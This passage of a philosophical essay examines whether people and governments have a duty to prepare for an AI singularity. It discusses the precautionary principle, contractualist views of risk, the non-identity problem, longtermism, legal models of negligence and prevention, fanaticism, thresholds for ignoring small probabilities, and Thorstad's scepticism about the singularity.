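Conditional commitments let people act together even when they disagree about probabilities. Some philosophers go further and deny that a duty is only as strong as the expected benefit of fulfilling it. They base duties on how people should act when nobody knows the probabilities, or on what people owe one another. On these views, a duty can be much stronger or weaker than its expected benefit would suggest.

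### Gardiner's precautionary principle

Under the 1992 United Nations climate convention, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Critics complain that people could use a general principle like this to stop any activity over any worry, however fanciful. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers them in *Ethics and climate change* (2010) by limiting the principle to particular situations.

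He borrows his conditions from John Rawls, who used them to identify the unusual cases in which people should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With one addition from Gardiner's 2006 article *A Core Precautionary Principle*, there are four:

- Nobody has reliable information about the probabilities.
- People care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that caution guarantees.
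- The other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic possibilities.

Suppose a cautious policy guarantees people 98% of the most they could have, while a bold policy gives them all of it if it goes well and nothing if it goes badly. Caution has the higher expected value only if the bold policy has more than a 2% chance of going badly. If Gardiner's conditions hold, people should choose caution without first finding out whether that chance is above 2%.

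We clearly lack reliable probabilities for a singularity. Nielsen's method gave probabilities from 0.2% to about 73%, and published estimates rest on personal judgment. Gardiner notes that the same is true of many climate projections, and that someone who trusts expert judgment may treat them as ordinary risks. So a person who accepts the surveys of AI researchers should probably use the basic test instead.

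Extinction and permanent rule by a tiny group are clearly unacceptable outcomes. The mass unemployment that Rubin fears is harder to classify, because a society might recover from it. Chalmers's argument bears on the realism condition, since it describes steps by which a singularity could happen, none of which conflicts with known physics. Applying that condition doesn't require a numerical probability, but it still depends on probability, because someone who thinks the chance is negligible will say that the possibility isn't realistic.

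Whether people have little to lose by being cautious depends on what caution involves. Chalmers's hundred researchers would cost about $20 million a year, which hardly anyone would miss. People could lose far more by halting AI altogether. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI halved death rates, a possibility Jones considered in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of delay would mean around 30 million more deaths.

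The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that this condition would confine Gardiner's principle to trivial cases. Gardiner replied that the price of a precaution matters less than what people give up to pay for it. If the world could prevent catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life by accumulating luxury goods two years more slowly, the loss would be relatively unimportant, even if its dollar value was huge. By this standard, an expensive safety programme could qualify if rich countries paid for it by giving up luxuries, but a precaution that delayed cures for fatal diseases could not. Precautions that look cheap one at a time can also add up. A country that gives up 1% of its income to guard against each of 20 dangers loses a fifth of its income.

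Rawls also assumed that people could not revise their choice, and whether a government can revise its choice depends partly on when a singularity might happen. If one could plausibly be five years away, a government that fails to prepare may have no chance to correct the mistake. If it is certainly a century away, later governments can correct it, so today's government has much less reason to use maximin.

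### When caution is also dangerous

The standard objection to precaution is that it can forbid every option. Building a superintelligence could lead to extinction, but so could failing to build one, if only a superintelligence could have stopped an engineered pandemic. A rule against any course that might end in catastrophe forbids both. It even forbids precautions, because discoveries from a safety programme might make dangerous systems easier to build.

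Gardiner's conditions avoid this contradiction. People should use maximin only if caution guarantees an acceptable minimum, so the principle doesn't apply when every option could realistically end in catastrophe. The requirement of realism also excludes far-fetched scenarios in which precautions backfire.

This is a good reply, but it gives no guidance on some of the most important choices. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that even climate policy doesn't fit Rawls's conditions. Rawls imagined one decision-maker with two well-defined options. In practice, a government with an ambitious climate policy may lose power to one that abandons it, or may drive polluting industries abroad. Nobody knows in enough detail how a carbon-free global energy system would work, and the measures that might create one have their own risks.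 The paper concludes that people have to weigh the risks on each side, a difficult task that a precautionary principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

A country that halts AI also has no guarantee of an acceptable outcome, because a rival may build a superintelligence first. Gardiner's principle better supports research and monitoring, which cost little and still allow a government to halt or continue later. Even these don't guarantee an acceptable outcome, so the reasoning behind the principle supports them, but a strict application of it does not.

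The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a more technical objection by proving that precaution conflicts with other plausible principles of rational choice. Some defenders of precaution replied that his results don't apply when people have no probabilities or can't compare the values at stake, but *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends them to those cases.

### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

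In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people should heed a prophecy of doom more than a prophecy of bliss. He reasoned that evolution takes small steps and can survive many mistakes, whereas modern technology takes large steps that leave little time for correction. Jonas also thought that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, so he would reject a 99% chance of paradise if the other 1% was extinction.

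Jonas made an exception for people trying to escape a supreme evil, who may risk everything, though people seeking a supreme good may not. This exception could matter a great deal for AI, because I. J. Good believed that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. If Good was right, building one might be a permissible gamble. Jonas's rule gives fears more weight than hopes, but it doesn't help people choose when they fear disaster both from building the machine and from not building it.

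Jonas also defended people whose warnings don't come true. In a passage quoted in *Technology, Philosophy and Faith*, from the Claremont Review of Books, he wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. This is a fair answer to critics who would call a safety programme a waste because no disaster followed. But someone who gave a baseless warning could say the same, so people need another way to tell which warnings to heed.

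### What each person could complain about

Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether people can justify an action to each person it affects. Suppose faulty equipment at a television station is giving a man painful electric shocks, and his rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left to play. Many people think they should free him however many viewers there are. Each viewer's annoyance is far less than the man's pain, and no one experiences the sum of all the annoyance.

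Contractualists disagree about how to apply this idea to risks. On the ex ante view, a person's complaint is weaker the less likely that person is to be harmed. On the ex post view, complaints depend on what will happen to the people who end up suffering, whoever they turn out to be.

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) describes a philanthropist who can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one in a million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. The research would save an expected 50 lives (100 million × 0.0000005), so expected value favours it.

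On the ex ante view, the philanthropist should save the patients. Each patient is almost certain to die without help, while the research reduces each citizen's chance of death by only five in ten million, so a patient's complaint is about two million times stronger than a citizen's.

On the ex post view, how the risk is spread matters. If each citizen faced a separate risk, as with a rare disease, about 100 would die without the research and about 50 with it. About 50 people would then each have as strong a complaint as each of the ten patients. If equally strong complaints add up, the philanthropist should fund the research, and the two views conflict.

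But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or nobody. The philanthropist can't tell the patients that 50 other people will die if the patients get the money, because almost certainly nobody will. Curran therefore discounts each citizen's complaint by how unlikely the research is to make a difference, so the money should again go to the patients. Zameska describes a version of the ex post view that considers the full outcome, however improbable. On this version, 100 million people each have a full complaint, so the money should go to the research.

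| View | Each citizen faces a separate risk | All citizens share one risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Research | Research |
| Ex ante | Patients | Patients |
| Ex post, with Curran's discount | Research | Patients |
| Ex post, with no discount | Research | Research |

A view that does not discount possible harms for being unlikely is hard to accept. Curran imagines a new flight path that would shorten many journeys but carry a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If that person's possible death counted in full, no amount of convenience could justify the route.

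In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) would discount complaints by objective rather than perceived risk. This could make a large difference for AI. If a company's design is certain to turn against its owners, the people it endangers would have a strong complaint even if the company reasonably thinks the danger is small.

### How much a preparation has to achieve

Curran's conclusion depends on how little the research reduces the risk, not on how small the risk was to begin with. Curran tests whether a small complaint can count against a large one by asking whether someone could refuse to save another person's life to avoid the smaller harm. A passer-by who sees a child choking across a dangerous road should help despite a tiny chance of being hit by a car. A five in ten million chance of death is not a good enough reason to let a child die. It is about the risk of driving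 250 miles, going by the figures in Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021).

With a 10% chance of a transition, the $5 billion programme in the earlier example lowers the overall chance of a bad outcome by one in 1,000. If the bad outcome would kill everyone, each person gains 2,000 times as much protection as in Curran's case. Many people would think a passer-by could refuse a one in 1,000 risk of death, so by Curran's test a large number of complaints of this size might outweigh the patients' complaints. A contractualist could therefore support an effective government programme and still tell a small donor to save the patients.

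Other philosophers think that even very small reductions in risk should sometimes take priority. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, says that nobody should take seriously a view that always puts saving one identified person before vaccinating a whole population, even if the vaccine would save billions of lives. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that preventing a small risk to many people should sometimes come first, contrary to the most popular ex ante and ex post views. Curran accepts that a plausible theory should at least permit people to work on catastrophic risks, but writes that there may be no theory that consistently does so and also forbids letting a man die to spare a crowd from inconvenience.

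### People who do not exist yet

A singularity in 20 years would mostly affect people who are already alive, while one in 150 years would affect no one alive today. At 60 million deaths a year, roughly 1.2 billion of today's eight billion people will have died within 20 years.

Views based on complaints face a problem because what people do now changes who will be born. Everyone comes from a particular egg and sperm, so a policy that affects where people work, whom they meet or when they have children soon leads to different children being born. After 150 years, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under a different policy.

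Suppose that people fail to prepare, and in 2176 their descendants live under a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power. If these descendants still have lives worth living, they can't say that preparation would have made them better off, because other people would have existed instead. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Even if we don't discount future benefits, so that the lives of people in 2176 matter as much as anyone's, it may still be true that nobody has made them worse off.

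Mogensen explores the problem through the case of a woman called Hiroko. If she conceives now, an infection will cause her child to be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that blindness lowers a person's welfare. Many people think Hiroko ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better, but doubts that she has a duty to wait.

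Mogensen reasons that Hiroko may have a blind child rather than no child, and may have no child rather than a sighted one, so it would be surprising if she were not permitted to have the blind child rather than the sighted one. He admits that permissions don't always combine like this. People may miss a lunch with a friend to attempt a dangerous rescue, and may play video games rather than attempt the rescue, but may not miss the lunch to play video games. So he claims only that anyone who thinks Hiroko must wait has to explain why, and he finds the usual explanations unconvincing.

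If Mogensen is right, someone might have a duty to prepare for a singularity in 20 years but not for one in 150, even with the same probability and the same number of victims. Greaves and MacAskill object to what this reasoning implies about climate change. Almost all the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If that removed the duty to help them, concern for people's welfare would give today's governments hardly any duty to limit climate change, which Greaves and MacAskill consider clearly wrong.

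Jonas's duty doesn't face the same difficulty, because people don't owe it to particular descendants. He asks them to act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas’ works*, 2004). The duty also covers extinction, which would leave no later generation to complain. But a reader who thinks every duty must be owed to someone will want to know why the duty to preserve humanity is an exception.

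Even if future people have complaints, Curran thinks most of those complaints will be weak. People can rarely predict how their actions will affect the distant future, so they can rarely change a future person's prospects by much. There are exceptions, such as leaving money in trust.

### Whether enormous stakes create a duty

Greaves and MacAskill want to show that people ought to give priority to the far future even if morality is not only about producing the best outcome. This view is called deontic strong longtermism, "deontic" meaning that it concerns what people ought to do rather than what would be best. Their argument has two premises:

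1. People ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor.
2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.

They also argue that the best options in these decisions are those that are best for the far future. The first premise allows absolute prohibitions, such as one on torture, and some personal freedoms that no stakes can override. It means only that minor freedoms give way when enough is at stake. In wartime, for instance, people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and accept danger.

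The resulting duty still depends on expected value, and so requires estimates, because the stakes in the argument are expected stakes. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. With 100 trillion future people, which Curran reports as a very conservative estimate, this would save a billion lives in expectation, at $1 each. Under much more pessimistic assumptions, which Greaves and MacAskill call unreasonable, the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in 100,000 and $1 billion removes only one part in 100,000 of that chance. The cost is then $100,000 per life, and buying mosquito nets would do more good. Critics also question whether a decision theory should give such small probabilities their full weight.

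Mogensen uses the case of the man at the television station to argue against the first premise. The enjoyment at stake can grow without limit as more people watch, but the rescuers should still interrupt the match, so high stakes alone do not create a duty. This is a good objection to the premise as a general rule, though a catastrophe would threaten people's lives and not just their entertainment.

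Mogensen puts more weight on the non-identity problem. He argues that if Hiroko may conceive without waiting, she could make the same choice repeatedly. Over enough repetitions, the difference between the better and worse plans becomes enormous, yet she never had a duty to choose the better one. This step is open to doubt, because a person may be free to refuse any particular request from a charity without being free to refuse every request for the rest of their life.

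Another critic, the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, argues that people should help others often enough but have no general duty to do the most good. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies with the case of someone with a finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. Pressing it requires no sacrifice, and refusing to press it because one prefers to support music would be indecent. If the person could instead press a button that supports the arts, some people might think either choice acceptable, but not if the first button would prevent a genocide.

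The reply is convincing for easy and reliable ways to prevent a disaster, such as pressing a button, but people can rarely be confident that preparing for a singularity will work. The essay also argues that good people want to act well, not only to avoid breaking a duty, so they have reason to choose the better option even if nobody could blame them for choosing another.

### Two models from law

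American courts have their own version of the basic test. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. When Judge Learned Hand decided the case in 1947, he compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Someone who fails to take the precaution is negligent if

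*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a $50 million safeguard would remove a one in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion accident at an AI company. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company would be negligent to go without the safeguard. If the chance were only one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $10 million and the company could reasonably leave the safeguard out.

The Hand formula follows expected value closely, but it applies only to people who owe the victim a duty of care. In most American states, a stranger who watches someone drown has no legal duty to help, however easy it would be. The formula also works less well for very large losses. If the company in the example is worth $20 billion, it can't pay for a $100 billion accident. Its owners' expected loss is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $20 billion, or $20 million, so they save money by leaving out a safeguard that the law requires.

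International law offers a model of a duty that begins before anyone suffers harm. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on preventing harm that hazardous activities in one country cause in another. They define risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. A factory that is likely to pollute a neighbour's river meets this definition, and so does a nuclear plant that will probably never have a serious accident. The definition excludes activities that are very unlikely to cause harm, if that harm would be significant but not disastrous.

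Once an activity meets the definition, the country where it takes place must require prior authorisation, base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm, notify countries likely to suffer and consult them on request. It must also take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. Probability still affects how much care is appropriate, but the country must assess the danger and warn its neighbours even if disaster is unlikely.

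The articles are a promising model for AI because they place the duty on the country where the danger originates. Chevalier worried that each government would leave the cost of prevention to others. Under these articles, a country that hosts a dangerous project can't do so. But the articles are not a binding treaty, and they cover only harm that comes through an activity's physical consequences. They clearly cover a leak of poisonous gas but might not cover the worldwide spread of a hostile computer program.

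### Why those who create the risk owe more

Under both negligence law and the Commission's articles, people who create a danger have greater duties than people who could merely help to reduce it. Many moral philosophers make the same distinction. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* describes a common view on which the moral reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons to provide benefits of a similar size.

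This difference can lower the probability at which a duty begins. A bystander should pay for the earlier $5 billion programme if the chance of a transition is above 5%. If a company building the technology has to give ten times as much weight to harm it would cause as to harm it would fail to prevent, its threshold falls to 0.5%. The number ten is only an illustration, and the extra weight should probably apply only to foreseeable harm, since almost any action will have some harmful effect in the distant future.

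Companies also keep much of the profit from a risky project while other people share the danger, usually without having agreed to it. Compensation might answer this complaint for smaller harms. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If a practice was justifiable to everyone beforehand, someone who is unlucky seems to have no complaint left. The ex post view explains it more easily, because it takes into account the person who ends up suffering. But nobody can compensate the victims of extinction, so whatever a developer owes them must take the form of prevention.

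Gardiner discusses a similar question about past carbon emissions. People commonly think that someone who breaks a thing should repair it, even if they broke it by accident. In Gardiner's example, an office worker eats a colleague's pizza, honestly believing it was free to take. The worker may not deserve blame but still has some special obligation to the colleague, who now has no lunch. By the same reasoning, if an AI system caused harm, a developer that honestly thought it was safe might still owe more than a bystander would. Today's developers would also find it hard to plead ignorance, since people have published warnings about advanced AI for decades.

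Gardiner adds that countries and corporations can remain responsible after the individuals who acted for them have died. This matters if a singularity is 60 years away, because few of today's executives will be alive then, but their companies and governments may still exist and have the resources to meet their obligations.

Governments can have a duty to prepare even if they do not build AI, because protecting their citizens is part of their role. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue that the case for giving weight to the far future may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. One possible reason is that institutions can have larger effects. Greaves and MacAskill consider a case in which $10 billion lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. A donor who gives $10,000 lowers it by only one in 100 billion, and could reasonably prefer a charity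 with more certain results. A government that could provide the whole sum has a stronger reason to act.

A developer's special duties begin when it starts to create the danger, which could be long before a singularity. A company that trains a model capable of speeding up AI research already has a reason to control what the model does and protect it from theft, even if the company expects superintelligence to be 30 years away. A scientist whose basic research might contribute to AI in the next century has a much weaker duty, because many other people will decide how to use the results, and they will know far more about the danger.

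## How far the duty rises and falls with probability

In the basic test, the benefit of a preparation is proportional to the chance of a transition. Philosophers have challenged this rule at very low and very high probabilities. If the stakes are high enough, the rule lets an extremely improbable disaster outweigh everything else people care about. When the danger is very high, some models imply that a greater risk gives people no more reason to act, or even less reason.

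### Pascal's mugging and the devil's offers

In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for it, so Pascal has to hand over the wallet if he maximises expected value. He could justify refusing on the grounds that bigger promises are harder to believe, but only if his credence falls at least as fast as the reward grows, and it is hard to explain why it should.

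Someone who thinks a singularity is almost impossible may feel that a plea to prepare for it works in the same way. The obvious response is to refuse all bets at very long odds, which means turning down at least one trade that looks like a bargain. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%, then for 100 years at about 99.8%, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a percent of its current value. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with less than a one in 10<sup>21</sup> chance of working, and dies that night.

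There are only three ways to respond. On a reckless theory, the person should accept every trade, including the last. On a timid theory, the person may stop somewhere, and so turn down an enormously larger payoff to avoid a tiny extra risk. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity is hard to accept in some cases. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. An improved machine would save 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people otherwise, which is clearly better. The next version would save 100,000 people 99% of the time and 998 otherwise. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10<sup>1,003</sup> people if it works and nobody if it fails. A timid theory may have to deny that this is better than the first machine, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from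 10% to 9.9%.

Recklessness also has problems, because it implies that any chance, however small, of an infinite reward is better than any finite reward. A reckless person would therefore have to spend their life looking for infinite rewards.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. It is nearly the same as recklessness, and few philosophers have defended it for its own sake. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) does so with the case of a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Its expected value is higher than that of the bednets even if that chance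 is one in 10<sup>100</sup>.

Wilkinson agrees that this seems absurd, but doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are good evidence that people neglect chances they should take seriously, but they don't show that people are wrong about chances of one in 10<sup>100</sup>, which are 98 orders of magnitude smaller.

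A better argument is that those who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. A common way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good the world can be. How much good an action does then depends on how close the world already is to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if enough wonderful things had happened in distant galaxies long ago, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty today would have almost no value. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended this kind of argument against two critics.

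Fanaticism alone would not create a duty to prepare for a singularity. It implies only that some payoff would be large enough to outweigh a tiny probability, and someone would still have to show that a particular project makes a good outcome more likely. When a project is supposed to raise the chance of a good outcome by only one in 10<sup>20</sup>, nobody has evidence that it is more likely to help than to do equally great harm. Whether fanaticism is true may stay unsettled for a long time, because every answer has a serious drawback, but the question matters much less for projects whose effects people have some evidence about.

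### Ignoring small chances

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have proposed that people may ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714.

Smith argues that people have limited time and can't calculate precisely, so any decision rule must allow a margin of error. Smith concludes that if people may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero, they may also ignore one with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that this rule would need a margin of error too. People who may ignore anything below one in a million could then ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything.

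Monton argues from the fact that each person lives only once. Maximising expected value works well for someone who takes thousands of similar gambles, because the wins and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough for that to happen with gambles that have a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. Wilkinson answers that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and countless people take such gambles, so some will succeed. This answer is reasonable for separate gambles, such as many small medical research projects, but less convincing for a singularity, which can happen only once and would affect everyone.

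Whether an outcome falls below a threshold also depends on how people describe it. Someone who gives a singularity a 10% chance could divide it into a million equally likely scenarios, each with its own date and design and a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. Ignoring all of them would mean ignoring the singularity. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a version called tail discounting, which avoids this problem. It gives almost no weight to the very best and very worst outcomes if the chance of anything at least that extreme is below the threshold. A 10% chance of disaster then counts, however finely someone divides it.

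Another defect of tail discounting is that a trader could get someone who follows it to pay for something they could have kept for free, as Kosonen explains in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. Cibinel, in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), argues more generally that any precise version of the view either leads back to fanatical conclusions or makes people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A threshold may still be a useful rule of thumb, but nobody has yet turned it into a satisfactory theory.

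Even a good theory of which probabilities are small enough to ignore might not excuse people from preparing. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) argues that the risks of extinction are not small enough to ignore. The future also doesn't have to be very large for preparation to matter, so people who ignore unlikely outcomes such as the settlement of space may still have reason to prepare. According to a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, another 265 years of human survival would be enough for work on AI safety to do more good than malaria nets.

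A rough calculation gives a similar number. Wilkinson cites an estimate that malaria nets prevent a child's death for about $3,700, so $1 billion would save about 270,000 children. If Greaves and MacAskill are right that $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, spending it that way does as much expected good as buying nets if preventing the catastrophe would save 27 billion lives. At ten billion lives per century, that is 270 years of future people. Most of the uncertainty comes from the one in 100,000 figure, which is a guess.

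### A likely transition and an unlikely contribution

Kosonen also considers the argument that a single person is too unlikely to make a difference. This may be the most tempting reason for an individual to do nothing, and it doesn't require doubting the singularity itself.

Suppose that the chance of a transition is 10%, and that if one comes, ten years of one researcher's work has a one in a million chance of deciding whether everyone lives or dies. The work then has a one in ten million chance of saving humanity, which amounts to 800 lives in expectation with eight billion people alive. It would cost $2 million at the earlier rate of $200,000 a year, and the same money spent on malaria nets would save about 540 children. The research is therefore slightly better, even without counting future generations. But someone who ignores all chances below one in a million would give it no value.

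Suppose that 10,000 people could do such work, each with a separate one in a million chance of making the difference if a transition comes. Together they would have about a 1% chance of deciding the result in that case, or one in 1,000 overall, the same as the $5 billion programme in the earlier example. This would save eight million lives in expectation. But if each of them applies the threshold to their own work, none of them will do it, and nobody will get this protection.

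Not every small chance adds up like this. If the chance of a transition were one in ten million, and one researcher's work would certainly decide the result, the expected benefit would again be 800 lives, but the other 9,999 people could not raise the chance of saving humanity above one in ten million. Similarly, if a million people hand their wallets to Pascal's mugger, they are no more likely to get their rewards than if only one person did, because all the rewards depend on the same unbelievable story.

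So a sensible threshold would apply to what a whole group can achieve. People already think this way about smaller risks. In a discussion of Greaves and MacAskill's argument, *Some thoughts on fanaticism* observes that a seatbelt makes almost no difference on any one journey, but people wear one as part of a commitment to reducing their overall risk. The essay concludes that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but that this doesn't justify unlimited sacrifices for a one in a million chance of an enormous payoff.

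A threshold for groups is harder to defend if each action should be judged only by its own consequences. It also requires people to decide which group they belong to. These difficulties hardly arise for a government, because it decides on the whole programme and, if the chance of a transition is 10%, it isn't acting on a tiny probability.

### Whether the estimates are good enough

A government might accept all this and still have no idea whether the chance is 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, before they developed their case for resilience. They acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to act on. But they add that governments have to set priorities, and that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion. They argue that forecasts of rare or unique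 events should not guide policy unless the event depends only on physics, as an asteroid's path does.

Forecasters' past records are little help in judging their forecasts of improbable events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent possible disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each of them 0.1%. If the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens. If the second is right, the chance is 90%. So even after 100 forecasts with no disasters, it would be hard to tell which forecaster was right, and a singularity offers at most one test.

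Defenders of forecasting have two good replies. One is that unreliable probabilities are a problem for everyone. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that licensing AI developers would make it worse. The other is that a government often needs to know only whether the probability is high enough to make a particular programme worthwhile, rather than its exact value.

Philosophers say that a person who can narrow a probability only to a range has an imprecise credence. Suppose a government's advisers put the chance of a transition in the next twenty years between 1% and 50%. The programme with a net cost of $100 million is worthwhile above 0.1%, so it is worthwhile at every probability in the range. A programme with the same effect that cost $60 billion would be worthwhile only above 60%, so it would not be worthwhile at any probability in the range. The $5 billion programme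 is worthwhile above 5%, which falls inside the range, so the advisers' estimate doesn't settle whether it is worthwhile.

The government then needs another rule. It could treat both choices as permissible, or it could compare their worst expected results, which both occur at a probability of 50%. At that probability, doing nothing has an expected loss of $1 trillion. The programme reduces this to $955 billion, including its own cost, so the government should choose it. This second rule makes a cautious government act on the highest probability in the range. It resembles Gardiner's precautionary principle but is milder. Anyone can strengthen the case for action by adding a higher estimate, so the range has to exclude estimates that nobody can support with reasons.

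Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, combines estimates for each step towards a catastrophe and reaches a best estimate of about 1.6%. He warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the average is 2.8%, but there is a 75% chance that the risk is 1% or less. Bates is right that the average would mislead most people, but a government that has to decide today should still use 2.8%, because the expected loss depends on the average. The spread mainly shows how much the government could gain by finding out which of the four numbers is closest.

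This dispute is easier to settle for one programme than in general. Evidence about particular steps may move the whole range of estimates above or below 5%, even though nobody can prove that the chance of a singularity is 4% rather than 6%.

### Thorstad's case for a low credence

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks the evidence supports a very low probability of a singularity. He uses "singularity" to mean that AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate for long enough to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow.

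Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs excellent evidence, and that people should give it very little credence until they have that evidence. Periods of accelerating growth usually end. For example, a 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

One reason growth could slow is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start.

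Whether progress slows depends on how fast the research effort grows. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each needed roughly 14% more research than the one before. If each doubling in the ability of AI systems made the next one 14% harder but also increased the total research effort by 20%, progress would speed up. If it increased the effort by only 10%, progress would slow down. The 14% is only an illustration, since improving AI may be much harder or easier than shrinking transistors. But Thorstad's evidence that ideas become harder to find doesn't show that AI progress must slow when AI systems can also do the research.

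He also argues that bottlenecks would limit the speed-up. If nine-tenths of a process can go infinitely fast but the last tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Building power stations and chip factories, for example, takes time. This is a strong argument against models in which intelligence becomes infinite. In one of Bostrom's models, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a century of progress into a decade, which is the transition that MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare for.

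Thorstad also cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and it isn't obvious whether the rating or the odds should be used to measure intelligence.

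Thorstad's criticism of his opponents' evidence is more persuasive. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to design the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but could not have done his work. Bostrom assumes in his model that improvements become easier as a system becomes more intelligent. He bases this on the history of computer chips and supposes that research effort stayed roughly constant, but it grew enormously.

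Thorstad gives no figure for his credence, and his arguments are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not stop research from going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, and a jump might be enough for AI to surpass human intelligence and change the world very quickly. Someone could agree with him about Good's intelligence explosion and still think a less extreme singularity fairly likely.

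Researchers could test the central claim by measuring, as AI improves, how much more research each further improvement requires and how much research the improved systems add. If the research added consistently grew faster than the research required, Thorstad's main reason for a low credence would no longer hold. If the research required consistently grew faster, Chalmers would lose the premise on which he thought his whole case might depend.

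### Why a higher risk may not strengthen the case

Thorstad also challenges the seemingly obvious view that people should do more about a danger when it is more likely. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and its later version, *High risk, low reward*, he uses a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that people who believe the risk of extinction is high have less reason than they think to reduce it.

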